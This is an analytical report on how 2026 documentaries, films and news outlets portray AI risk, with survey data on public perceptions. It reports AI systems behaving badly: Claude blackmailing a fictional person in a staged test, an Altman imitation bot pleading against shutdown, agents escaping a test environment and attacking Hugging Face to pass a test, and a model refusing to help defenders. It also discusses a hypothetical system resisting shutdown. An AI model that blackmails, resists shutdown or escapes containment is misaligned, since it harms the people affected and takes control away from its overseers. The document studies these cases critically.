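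This is more guidance than the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 offered. Yet someone who has just heard that AI may kill their children might not think that switching chatbots is enough. MIRI calls the film "a great place to start" but wants a long-term international ban on building AI smarter than people. A demand that specific would have made it harder for Roher's team to keep the film nonpartisan, as they wanted. He has said he doesn't want the subject to become political, though he expects it will. *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, on the film site RogerEbert.com, praised him for trying to start a conversation rather than draw conclusions.

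### Four other films

Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*, which also premiered at Sundance in January 2026, looks for the danger in AI's history. She opens with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and that was soon praising Hitler. She then traces the idea of "artificial intelligence" back to eugenics, the movement to improve humanity through selective breeding. She argues that modern notions of intelligence come from people who wanted to rank human beings, and that a small group of technology companies now uses those notions to gather power. Her speakers are philosophers, historians and cultural critics. She deliberately left out industry figures, saying "I wouldn't trust a story that featured their voices".

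That choice prevents the companies from setting the terms of the discussion and gives viewers somebody to blame. It also means that nobody from the industry has to answer an awkward question on camera, as Altman does in Roher's film. The history in Veatch's film is also a limited guide to risk, because an idea's ugly origin doesn't tell us whether a system built decades later will be safe. Bui thought the eugenics argument was the film's most original contribution, but found that Veatch mostly leaves viewers with a bleak reality.

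Adam Bhala Lough made *Deepfaking Sam Altman* because Altman ignored months of requests for an interview. Lough commissioned an engineer in India to build a "Sam Bot" that looks and talks like Altman, and made it the star. His lawyers warned him of trouble, but Lough felt justified because OpenAI had released a chatbot that sounded very like the actress Scarlett Johansson after she had refused to lend it her voice. The satire is apt because Lough does to Altman what Altman's company seemed to have done to Johansson, and it places responsibility on Altman personally.

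The bot then pleads with Lough not to switch it off, "for the sake of the greater good". Liedtke sees this as a sign of AI's tendency to manipulate people and preserve itself. The scene is better evidence of manipulation than of self-preservation, because a program built to imitate a persuasive man who believes in AI would probably speak up for AI whether or not it had anything like a wish to survive.

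Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* relies on testimony, above all from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel prize-winner whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI. In Creamer (2026), published in *BTS*, Holt explains that Channel 4, the British broadcaster, asked for a film about AI in 2024 and that his team came to the subject as complete outsiders. They found footage from the late 1980s of people in a television studio laughing at Hinton for believing that computers might one day think. The clip encourages viewers to feel that those who mocked him were wrong and that people should listen this time. This is effective storytelling, but it's a weak argument because Hinton could be right about neural networks and still be wrong about extinction.

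Holt then turns to Hassabis and Altman, and to what he calls a story of "power, ambition and greed". He also filmed Megan Garcia, whose son Sewell killed himself after a prolonged relationship with a chatbot. Holt sees her loss as an example of what happens when companies race to release a product without enough safeguards. This gives the existential warning and the present harm a common cause, which is harder to see in Roher's film because it presents one camp after another. Weitzman (2026), in *‘AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About’ Review*, came away thinking that the people who made AI might be scarier than the technology.

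Netflix's *Instadocs: AI Gone Wild*, a 27-minute film released on 12 October 2026, reconstructs the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It is the only one of the five built around a real loss of control. Journalists and investigators tell the story, and the producers used AI-generated voices to read out the agents' messages to one another.

| Film | Who guides the viewer | Main threat | Who or what is to blame | Remedy |
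|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Doc* | An expectant father | Extinction, set against huge benefits | The race between companies | Talk about it, vote, choose what to buy |
| *Ghost in the Machine* | Historians, philosophers and critics | Concentrated power | Silicon Valley and the eugenicists before it | Question the industry and regulate it |
| *Deepfaking Sam Altman* | The director and an imitation Altman | Machines that charm and manipulate | Altman | Confront the anxiety openly |
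| *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* | Hinton | An uncontrolled race, with deaths already | Ambitious founders | Public awareness and safeguards |
| *AI Gone Wild* | Journalists, investigators and the agents' voices | Agents that escape control | The agents, with OpenAI behind them | Left open |

Two people might both say they had seen a documentary about the dangers of AI, yet want different responses to those dangers. Someone who saw only *Ghost in the Machine* might support breaking up large companies, while someone who saw only *AI Gone Wild* might want better-guarded test environments.

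### Is the balance false?

Weiss-Blatt accuses Roher of false balance, which means presenting two views as equally sound when the evidence overwhelmingly favours one. She objects to his putting Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, next to Yudkowsky, whom she introduces as a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction.

Her charge depends on the evidence being as lopsided as she says. In the large survey that Field cites, the worry was common among machine-learning authors. They may be mistaken, but a worry that so many researchers share is not a fringe belief that a director should leave out. Yudkowsky's own position is much stronger than the claim that a catastrophe is possible. MIRI holds that humanity, with its current understanding, could not survive the creation of superintelligence. Viewers who took him for a typical worried researcher would be misled.

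Weiss-Blatt makes a stronger point when she asks for more background on the speakers, since viewers deciding how far to trust them would want to know what measures they support. Yudkowsky has written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and Connor Leahy, another pessimist in the film, has called for a 20-year pause in AI development. Neither proposal shows that their forecasts are wrong, because people who expect extinction would naturally support drastic measures.

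The film places Harris between the pessimists and the optimists and gradually adopts his view, according to Techdirt. Weiss-Blatt points out that his Center for Humane Technology received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. The money was for policy work and "messaging cohesion" among people concerned with existential risk. She offers no evidence that any of it paid for the film, and the Associated Press reported that Harris had no financial stake in the film's success. The grant also doesn't show that he changed his views to get it, because funders usually look for people who already agree with them. But it does show that he belongs with the pessimists, and Roher could have told viewers so in a sentence.

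Charles Pulliam-Moore, reviewing the film for The Verge, had nearly the opposite complaint. In his headline, "The AI Doc is an overwrought hype piece for doomers and accelerationists alike", he accuses Roher of serving both doomers and accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. He wrote that many of AI's champions and detractors talk about it in hyperbole that sounds like advertising copy. He admired the art direction but thought Roher had barely used his remarkable access, and he wanted a primer on how AI is already affecting people's lives.

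Other writers have developed this objection. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the two camps are less different than they look, because both proclaim the technology's awesome power. Yomoyomo notes that Anthropic warned of existential risk in its share prospectus, and suspects that such warnings also serve as a sales pitch. That suspicion is fair when the warning comes from a chief executive, though a claim that is good for business can still be true. A sales motive explains much less about MIRI, which has no AI model to sell and wants to stop everyone from building one.

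Roher and Tyrell don't appear to have answered either review point by point, but their stated aims are a partial reply. Roher compared the job to making a film about China or the Bible in 90 minutes, and he never claimed to be a referee. That is a reasonable defence of what he left out, but it doesn't excuse any errors in the film. A narrator who stands in for people who know nothing about the subject needs someone off camera to check the facts.

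### Three disputed claims

Weiss-Blatt lists three statements that she calls misleading or false. One concerns an experiment at Anthropic in which its model Claude blackmailed a fictional person at a company. Roher asks whether anybody taught it to do that, and the researcher Jeffrey Ladish says it learned to on its own. Techdirt replies that Anthropic's staff put the model under strong pressure and went through hundreds of prompts before they got this result. Both accounts could be accurate, since a model can blackmail someone without having been trained to, in a situation designed to bring that out. Such a test shows what a model is capable of, but it gives very little evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. Viewers who don't hear about the hundreds of prompts will probably overestimate the frequency.

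Leahy claims that selling a sandwich to the public is more heavily regulated than developing AI. Weiss-Blatt calls this false, since laws on consumer protection, discrimination, privacy and much else already apply to AI. She has shown that AI is not lawless, but most of the laws she lists address harm from products already in use. Leahy was talking about development, and a food inspector can close a kitchen before anyone falls ill. His slogan is defensible on that narrow reading, but an audience unfamiliar with the subject is more likely to hear, wrongly, that no law covers AI at all.

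The last dispute is over the journalist Karen Hao's warning in the film that data centres could leave people at risk of running out of drinking water. Weiss-Blatt answers that Hao had to correct a figure in her book that was wrong by a factor of 4,500. She adds that data centres in Maricopa County, Arizona, used about 905 million gallons of water in a year, while the county's golf courses used 29 billion. The comparison is good evidence against the idea that AI is draining the state, but it can't rule out a shortage in a town with a small supply. Nor does the error in Hao's book settle whether her claim in the film is true. That claim is hard to disprove because she hedges it with "potentially", though a frightened viewer is likely to forget the hedge.

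### A complaint from the victim of the attack

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, gave Netflix an interview for *AI Gone Wild* and then denounced the result. He said he spent more than two hours with the crew trying to correct mistakes and explain that agents are technical systems, not aliens. In his view, the filmmakers still chose to frighten people to attract viewers. *为博流量渲染末日叙事，Hugging Face CEO 吐槽 Netflix《AI 失控》纪录片*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes footage of evil robots between the interviews and a scene in which the journalist Kevin Roose says that watching the agents organise was almost like seeing a cult form.

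Roose also describes the agents as paranoid about "poison". The word comes from their logs, where one wrote that it had looked up a complete string of text and poisoned itself. Programmers often call contaminated data "poisoned", so the line may be much less strange than it sounds when a human-like voice reads it aloud.

Steve Yaccino, who ran the production, explained the voices when the film came out, about a week before Delangue's complaint. In *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents' Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack* (Pozirekides, 2026), published on Netflix's own site, he said that the report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, shows the agents disagreeing with one another and using exclamation marks and words of awe and surprise. The team wanted to capture that range, so they tried various prompts in AI voice tools and picked the versions they liked best. The range in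 the report is a good reason to give the agents different manners of speaking, but the producers still chose the tone themselves, because an exclamation mark in a log doesn't specify one.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *بين الحقيقة والإثارة... وثائقي «نتفليكس» يضع الذكاء الاصطناعي تحت المجهر* (2026) raises the question of whether the voices mislead people, which remains open. They did not mislead Playtech's reviewer, whose *REVIEW „AI Gone Wild”, documentarul de pe Netflix* praised the film for making clear that the agents had not become conscious or decided to conquer the world, but had pursued the goals they were given in ways nobody expected. But a technology journalist is better prepared to draw that distinction than most Netflix subscribers.

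Delangue also complained that the film left out how poorly OpenAI had contained and monitored its agents. Another omission, he said, was that a closed AI model, following its built-in safety rules, had refused to keep helping his staff defend themselves, so they switched to an open one. Hugging Face makes money from open models, so he had a commercial reason to want this included, but his point about containment doesn't depend on that interest. He also wanted the film to stress that companies must answer for what their agents do, according to the Turkish report *Hugging Face CEO'su, Netflix'i yapay zeka belgeselinde felaket gibi göstermekle suçladı* (2026), which added that Netflix had not yet commented.

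Netflix asks in its description of the film who is responsible when a swarm of agents causes harm. It also asks, "Did AI just commit a felony?", which invites viewers to think of the agents as the criminals. Gebru had already objected to this way of talking about AI incidents in an interview that yomoyomo quotes. When a bridge collapses, she said, people ask who built such a flimsy bridge and whether anyone inspected it, not why the bridge decided to fall.

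### Three years or three months

Roher's team thought they might finish in a year, but the film took almost three. The producer Diane Becker said that "literally the minute we started making it, it was out of date". Tyrell responded by looking for an "evergreen" version of the story that would stay relevant as the news changed, and he admitted that a film released a year earlier or later would have looked very different.

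Much of Roher's documentary is still relevant, and some of its warnings sound more plausible than they did when it was released. In *Un documentar nou pe Netflix arată „care-i faza” cu AI-ul* (September 2026), the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 pointed out that dangers the film's experts had described as possibilities were now in the news, including AI systems that got out of their test environments. Roher had to use the blackmail experiment, which critics could dismiss as staged. If the film had been released eight months later, he could have used the break-in at Hugging Face, where the researchers had not meant the agents to leave the test.

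Viewers who watched the film in March heard Amodei say in his interview that nobody could stop the train. By mid-September he was publicly asking the whole industry to slow down, and yomoyomo, who saw the film around then, was taken aback and suspected him of posturing. The two positions are compatible if he meant that no company could stop alone. A viewer who knows only the film would still have a badly outdated idea of what he wants.

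AI was changing so fast that Holt thought it foolish to try to keep up, so he left out technical matters and built the film on Hinton's life, most of which had already happened. The film took about two years from commission to broadcast and should date slowly. However, viewers learn a great deal about Hinton and less about why his warning might be right.

*AI Gone Wild* came out three months after the attack and less than seven weeks after OpenAI published its own investigation. People who had heard about the break-in could watch it while they still remembered the news. But Delangue said Hugging Face still lacked a lot of information about what had happened. If later findings change the account, Netflix can add a caption or make another episode, but many October viewers won't see the update.

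## What fiction has taught audiences to expect from AI

Netflix did not have to explain the evil robots in *AI Gone Wild*. In the stock story about dangerous AI, a machine becomes conscious, hates the people who made it and comes after them in a metal body. Most Americans came across this story long before they used a chatbot. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that in a 2016 CBS News poll, only 19% of Americans had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*.

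### The films and the picture they left behind

*The Terminator* (1984) has shaped what audiences expect from AI more than any other work of fiction. Skynet, a military computer network, decides to exterminate humanity and sends a robot back in time to kill the mother of a future resistance leader. The robot looks like Arnold Schwarzenegger until its flesh burns away and leaves a steel skeleton with red eyes. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal point out in *Scary Robots* that tabloids often print a picture of that robot beside even fairly harmless stories about AI.

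Other famous films fit the picture less well than people might remember. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has no body apart from the ship. It kills most of the crew after learning that the astronauts plan to disconnect it, which it says would jeopardise the mission. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager hacks into a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war. The computer can't tell the game from reality and tries to launch real missiles to win. Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina* (2014), has a body and may be conscious. She deceives a young programmer and leaves him locked in, but her need to escape from her maker's house explains most of what she does, without any hatred of humanity.

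Recent films mix the two kinds of story. In *M3GAN*, which opened in American cinemas in January 2023, an engineer tells a robot doll to protect an orphaned girl from physical and emotional harm, and the doll starts killing anyone who upsets her. This is a good illustration of a badly chosen goal until the last act, when the doll turns on the girl and becomes an ordinary villain. The enemy in *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and its 2025 sequel is the Entity, an AI that has no body, spreads through computer networks and recruits human helpers. It still has a mind of its own and wants to destroy people. (The drama *Artificial*, about Sam Altman's brief removal from OpenAI, is about the people who build AI.)

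The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the aggressive machines of Western fiction with the AI of Japanese fiction, which is more often a friend or a tool, like the robot cat Doraemon. It also criticises films, including *Ex Machina*, for sexualising AI. The society, Britain's national academy of sciences, worked with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge on the full report, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*. That report drew on four workshops with more than 150 experts, so it is a better guide to what the stories contain than to what audiences take from them.

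### Why a wrong goal is enough

Researchers who warn of existential risk worry about a very capable AI system whose goal differs, perhaps only slightly, from what people wanted. Such a system wouldn't have to be conscious, hate anyone or have a body to be dangerous. Suppose a company gives one the job of keeping an electricity grid running as cheaply as possible. The system can't do that job if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this, even if it feels nothing. Money and computing power would also help it, as they would with almost any other goal (the instrumental convergence that Field asked about).

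An AI system that can write code, move money and persuade people could also do a lot of damage without a body. The Royal Society (2017) pointed out that stories concentrate on human-like AI, but real AI includes systems that are distributed or embedded in larger ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to pass a test were much closer to the computer in *WarGames* than to Skynet.

The mistake about consciousness matters most in practice. Someone who thinks the danger begins when a machine becomes conscious will be reassured to hear that today's AI is not, though this has very little bearing on the risk. Explanation can shift this belief. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) tested several definitions of AI on members of the public. The two that worked best helped people understand that AI detects patterns in data and made them focus less on the idea that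 AI is sentient. Campaigners should use this result carefully, because people who conclude that AI "only" finds patterns may also find it harder to believe that it could escape human control.

### What people say when asked about AI

Films and television shows are among the main places people say they learn about AI. In July 2019, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries and found that 40% had learned about AI from films or television shows. That was almost as many as from television reports (42%) or social media (45%), and three times as many as from using an AI product (13%). One American wondered whether anyone else watched science fiction and wrote, "It ALWAYS ends badly". These figures don't measure which sources people believed.

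Several years before ChatGPT, Cave and colleagues surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom and asked those who had heard of AI to describe it as they would to a friend. Of the 622 who did, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 people mentioned fiction. The film mentioned most often was *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, possibly because of its title.

The researchers then showed respondents eight statements, four hopes and four fears, drawn from English-language stories about AI. Respondents said whether they had heard each one in the media or in conversation, and rated it on two ten-point scales, from concerned to excited and from unlikely to likely. The percentages below for concern, excitement and likelihood count only people who chose one of the three points at the relevant end of the scale.

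| What AI might do | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make us over-reliant on machines and replace humans in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Cater to us so well that we prefer AI to people | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
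| Revolutionise medicine so that we live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Enhance our bodies until we are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

Cave and colleagues call the third statement "Uprising". While 16% of respondents thought it unlikely, nearly twice as many thought it likely, though only about one in five expected it to affect them in their lifetime. The label suggests Skynet, but respondents read only that computers might become more powerful than us, which many AI researchers would also say. They could have heard it from a scientist on the news as easily as in a film. Fiction may have had some influence, since 48% of men had heard the statement, compared with 39% of women, and the researchers suggest this may be because science fiction was aimed at boys for most of its history.

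*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a March 2020 survey that asked 1,936 American adults what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Of these, 11% named science fiction and 29% mentioned robots. Only 56 people, or about 3%, said that AI would take over or end the world.

The share is far higher in the newest study, *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026), which is based on interviews with 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or technology. Fifty referred to science fiction without being prompted. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of them had brought it up themselves. Even people who avoid the genre know its plots. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one student said.

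The gap between the two studies probably has more to do with the type of question than the type of person, though sixty students in one city can't represent the public. Cave and colleagues asked people to define AI, while Vicsek and Pinter asked students to imagine a very negative future, however unlikely. Few people seem to think of AI as something out of a film until someone asks them to picture it going wrong, as anyone warning about AI does.

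Fiction may be losing some of its role in shaping what people expect from AI. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed half the students in their study before ChatGPT came out and half in 2024–25, and the later group relied more on their own experience of AI. Some in that group thought using AI had shown them that films exaggerated. Others wondered what would come next if a chatbot could already talk so fluently.

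### Do killer robots help or hurt a real warning?

People who work on AI risk disagree about whether to welcome films about killer robots. Some think that decades of these films have made a true warning sound like a film plot, so listeners dismiss it. Others think that without the films, listeners would have no picture of the danger and the warning would mean nothing to them.

The Budapest interviews give some support to both. Most students thought the films exaggerated, and they tended to place such extreme outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few disliked the gloom so much that it made them more positive about AI. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because they resemble science fiction, though they did not test this by giving anyone a real warning. But only six students called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and most saw some truth in it. Students could also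 describe a catastrophe quickly and in detail (one answered only "Like the Matrix!"), while the good futures they described were vague or went little further than better robot vacuum cleaners. Perhaps fiction helps people imagine the danger but also lets them treat it as distant. That would fit the American polls in which a third of people see a high risk of extinction and very few vote on it, though competition from more immediate worries explains those polls at least as well.

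Asteroids offer a precedent for fiction helping people take a threat seriously. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, says the advisers on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, both from 1998, wanted to reduce the "giggle factor" around asteroid impacts. He thinks the films succeeded and led to public hearings. But an asteroid in a film is much like a real one, so viewers who take it seriously have understood the threat, whereas taking the Terminator seriously may lead them to worry about the wrong thing.

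Experiments have tested parts of the dispute. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned people in the March 2020 survey to see different sentences and pictures. Some read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, some that it "could spell the end of humanity", some both and some neither. One group saw pictures of familiar voice assistants, another saw friendly robots, a third saw Skynet's logo with a Terminator and Ultron (the villain of an *Avengers* film), and a fourth saw no picture.

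The menacing pictures had no effect by themselves. Support for developing and funding AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, was lowest (2.22) among people who saw them together with the sentence about the end of humanity, and highest (2.70) among those who got the hopeful sentence with the voice assistants. This is modest evidence against the pessimistic view that killer robots make warnings seem ridiculous, because in that case the first group should have dismissed the warning. The effect was small, and the researchers measured support immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the pictures made extinction more believable or whether the effect lasted a week.

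On the website Good Authority, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter report finding even less of an effect in a survey of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Calling the weapons "killer robots" neither increased opposition to them nor made people take the issue less seriously. Asking people about science fiction films first did not increase opposition either. Those who had seen a lot of such films were more opposed, especially after being reminded of them, but they were a small minority and may have differed from everyone else in other ways.

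Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,205 of their respondents again six months later. Watching science fiction did not by itself predict any change in support for AI. Heavier viewing was associated with a less favourable shift among people who often talked about technology, but a more favourable shift among people who followed technology news. How viewers interpret the films may therefore depend on what else they hear about AI.

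A better experiment would give everyone the same warning from the same researcher. One group would see it with a picture of the Terminator, another with a sentence saying the danger has nothing to do with killer robots, another with an account of the Hugging Face attack, and another with nothing added. The experimenters would ask how believable and urgent the danger seemed, then check a month later who could still explain it. No published study appears to have done this. Even that experiment could only test the effect of reminding people of the films. To learn whether a warning would register without them, researchers would need people who had never absorbed the stock picture, and the student who hadn't seen *The Terminator* shows how hard they would be to find.

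### How *WarGames* reached the White House

*WarGames* is the clearest case of a film about a dangerous computer that changed policy. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* collects the memories of people involved. The film's writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation. Ware told them that a hacker could get into supposedly sealed military systems because officers left a way in so they could work from home at weekends. According to Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, Ware had been telling the Defense Department about such intrusions for years, and it had ignored him.

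Lasker's parents were old friends of the Reagans, so he called Nancy Reagan's office and arranged a screening. The president watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after its release. Four days later, he described the plot to officials and members of Congress, some of whom tried not to smirk. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think."

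Memos and working groups followed, and on 17 September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a confidential directive on the security of government computers and telecommunications. It warned that foreign intelligence agencies were already breaking into such systems extensively. It also put the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, in charge of protecting those systems. Congress later took that power away because members did not want the agency involved in Americans' daily lives. *WarGames* also influenced Congress, where committees watched clips from it while considering the first federal laws against hacking.

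Most of the story about Reagan's question comes from one book, Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, which New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* also relies on. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the screening, confirms that Reagan raised the film with members of Congress afterwards. But he denies that films shaped Reagan's views on nuclear weapons, which he says Reagan formed much earlier. His denial doesn't contradict Kaplan, whose claim is about computer security.

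The film worked partly because specialists already understood the threat. Donald Latham, who answered Reagan's question and drafted the directive, had worked at the NSA and knew how vulnerable the computers were. A president who asked a similar question about runaway AI might get a much less definite answer, because the experts disagree. The film's success is also weak evidence about mass audiences, since the viewer who mattered most was a president who could order his generals to investigate.

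Officials in Washington also responded to only half of the plot. Reagan asked whether someone could break into the military's computers, and the directive and the laws dealt with hackers. The machine that pursued the wrong goal got far less attention, although one general saw the point before the film was made. James Hartinger, whose command the writers visited during their research, was pleased that the film would argue for keeping people in control of nuclear weapons because, he said, the Defense Department kept pressing him to remove people from the process to save time.

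### *Slaughterbots* and the campaign against autonomous weapons

The Future of Life Institute made the short film *Slaughterbots* (2017) with the computer scientist Stuart Russell to support a ban on autonomous weapons, and campaigners showed it at a United Nations meeting in Geneva. It opens with a product launch, where a salesman on stage shows off a drone that fits in his hand. The drone recognises a face and fires an explosive charge into the head of a dummy. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and student activists. At the end, Russell tells viewers that the technology already exists in separate parts.

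The film avoids nearly everything in the stock picture of AI. Its drones do exactly what their owners want, and they don't become conscious or hate anyone. That makes it a warning about people who misuse AI, and it gives viewers something specific to ask for, which few films about AI do. But because the drones always obey, a viewer could believe everything in the film and learn nothing about losing control of AI.

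The film's influence is much harder to trace than that of *WarGames*, because no official is known to have ordered anything after watching it. Governments were already discussing autonomous weapons when it came out, so even a treaty would be hard to credit to it. Older films may have made people readier to fear such weapons. Paul Scharre, an expert on these weapons quoted by ICDS (2018), an Estonian security institute, wondered whether anyone would fear them if James Cameron had never made *The Terminator*. Young and Carpenter's survey suggests that people would. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when asked to explain their fears, and most gave moral or practical reasons for not letting a machine decide whom to kill.

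Campaigners may still gain from the association with films. In a separate article, Carpenter reports that support for a ban campaign was the same whether or not pollsters used the words "killer robots", but that the phrase seemed to affect how the media covered it.

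## How news organisations report AI risk

When Kelley and colleagues asked people in 2019 where they had learned about AI, they mentioned television reports about as often as films. Unlike screenwriters, who can invent a catastrophe, reporters usually have to wait for something to happen.

### What makes a danger newsworthy

Editors are more likely to run a story about a danger if something has just happened, a named person will talk about it, people are arguing over it, or a decision is due. An incident can supply all of these. The break-in at Hugging Face had a date, a victim whose staff gave interviews and a culprit that most readers had heard of, and the investigators' findings gave reporters a second story weeks later. Smaller incidents make news for much the same reasons. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) mentions coverage of a chatbot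 that encouraged a man to "kill the queen of England".

A forecast that AI will escape human control has few of these advantages. It isn't tied to an event, so an editor has no particular reason to print it today, and a reporter can't interview anyone who has suffered from it. Campaigners get round this by creating an event. The open letter of March 2023 came with a demand for a six-month pause. The extinction statement two months later offered conflict, because company heads were warning about their own products. This is hard to repeat, because another letter making the same claim would probably need bigger names or a new demand to get the same attention.

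Before ChatGPT, leading American newspapers wrote very little about AI's distant future. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analysed 208 articles about AI that the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* published between July 2021 and June 2022. Of these, 90% focused on the present and five were only about the future. Only a few mentioned that AI might threaten humanity's existence, and five mentioned mass unemployment.

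In the same sample, 41% of articles compared the present with the future, and the vast majority of those expected AI to improve things in at least some respects. Articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion were almost four times as likely to predict a brighter future as articles that quoted only people without one. So editors will print a prediction if it comes with something new. A researcher who fears a product can offer only a prediction, while the company launching it can also provide an event and a spokesman.

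### How often existential risk appears

Allaham and his co-authors studied which AI harms the world's news media report. They searched a database of online news for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that contained any of 41 keywords about AI. After dropping outlets that didn't fit their criteria and pages they couldn't open, they had 42,853 articles from 27 countries. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out 16,312 that reported at least one harm, summarise the harms and sort them into categories.

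The researchers started with a list of risks drawn from government and company policies. The list had no category for existential risk, so they added one after finding the subject in the news.

| Kind of harm | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Loss of privacy, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, damage to self-worth | 14.2% |
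| Content safety | Images of child abuse, help with making weapons | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Carbon emissions, mining for chip materials | 1.9% |

An article could fall into several categories. The existential share comes to about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of all those collected, because most articles about AI reported no harm.

These percentages are rough. The researchers checked GPT-4o against 1,060 summaries that they had sorted by hand, and its average score was 0.60, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They kept only the six categories in which it had found at least 70% of the cases they had identified. In some of those, they judged that more than a third of the summaries it had included belonged elsewhere. They also couldn't get most of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls, so the sample leans towards news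 that people can read for free, which is no drawback in a study of mass audiences.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) reported a second analysis, of 12,385 articles from six countries over the same period. It used different categories, and GPT-4o matched the human coders much better (0.90). About 20% of the American articles mentioned harms under the heading of AI safety, failures and limitations. That category also includes chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break, so the 20% greatly overstates the share of coverage devoted to losing control of AI.

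None of these counts goes beyond 2024, so they cannot show whether the break-in at Hugging Face gave existential risk a larger share of the news.

### Left-wing and right-wing outlets

Right-wing outlets in the 27-country study mentioned existential risk a little more often than left-wing ones (9.1% of articles against 6.8%) and environmental harm much less often (0.7% against 2.4%). The political labels come from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources. Outlets it rated least biased reported less on nearly every kind of risk than those at either political extreme.

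Left-wing and right-wing outlets can also mean different things by the same risk. In the six-country study, 36.1% of articles in right-wing American outlets mentioned discrimination or toxic content, compared with 24.9% in left-wing ones. Left-wing outlets wrote about software that denied mortgages to applicants of colour, while right-wing outlets wrote about chatbots biased against conservatives and about Google's Gemini drawing America's founding fathers as people of colour. On AI safety, left-wing outlets tended to stress that the systems were unreliable, while right-wing outlets tended to stress that they might become powerful enough to cause extinction.

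This is a change from the pattern that Brennen, Howard and Nielsen found in Britain in 2018, when discrimination was a subject for left-leaning outlets and those on the right concentrated on economics and national security, according to Allaham and colleagues. (Interest in AI was already growing by then. Fast and Horvitz, who went through three decades of the *New York Times* for a study published in 2017, were among several researchers to record a sharp rise in coverage.)

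The American figures seem inconsistent with the polls. By October 2026, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction, although right-wing outlets had given the subject slightly more attention two years earlier. The coverage may have changed since then, or the gap of two percentage points may be too small for readers to notice.

### Does extinction take space from present harms?

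People who work on bias, surveillance or labour rights sometimes object that talk of extinction pushes present harms out of the news. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* praises some reporters but criticises "sensationalist coverage focused on killer robots". Researchers can test the objection by measuring how much space each subject gets in the news. Whether stories about extinction make readers worry less about other things is a separate question, which experiments can test.

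For every article in the 27-country study that mentioned existential risk, seven mentioned a societal harm and more than four mentioned a legal or rights-related one. Some of the societal harms were forecasts, such as jobs that AI might take in future, so the lead of present harms over existential risk is smaller than these ratios suggest, but only a very large correction would reverse it.

A weaker form of the objection may still hold. An average over almost three years can hide a few weeks, such as those after the extinction statement, when existential risk may have dominated coverage. The researchers also counted any mention of a harm, so a passing sentence counted as much as a front-page investigation. Environmental campaigners have the best grounds for complaint, since environmental harms appeared in only about a quarter as many articles as existential risk did. But that doesn't show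 that existential risk displaced environmental harms. Editors may have had little interest in electricity consumption until people started objecting to data centres near their homes.

To show that reports of extinction risk displaced reports of present harms, a study would have to find that the latter became rarer or shorter as the former increased. None of these studies tested for that. Both kinds of story could have grown together, because the space for AI news is not fixed and coverage surged after ChatGPT came out. An editor who had to choose would usually run a story about a lawsuit with a plaintiff and a court date over one about a forecast.

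### Who gets quoted

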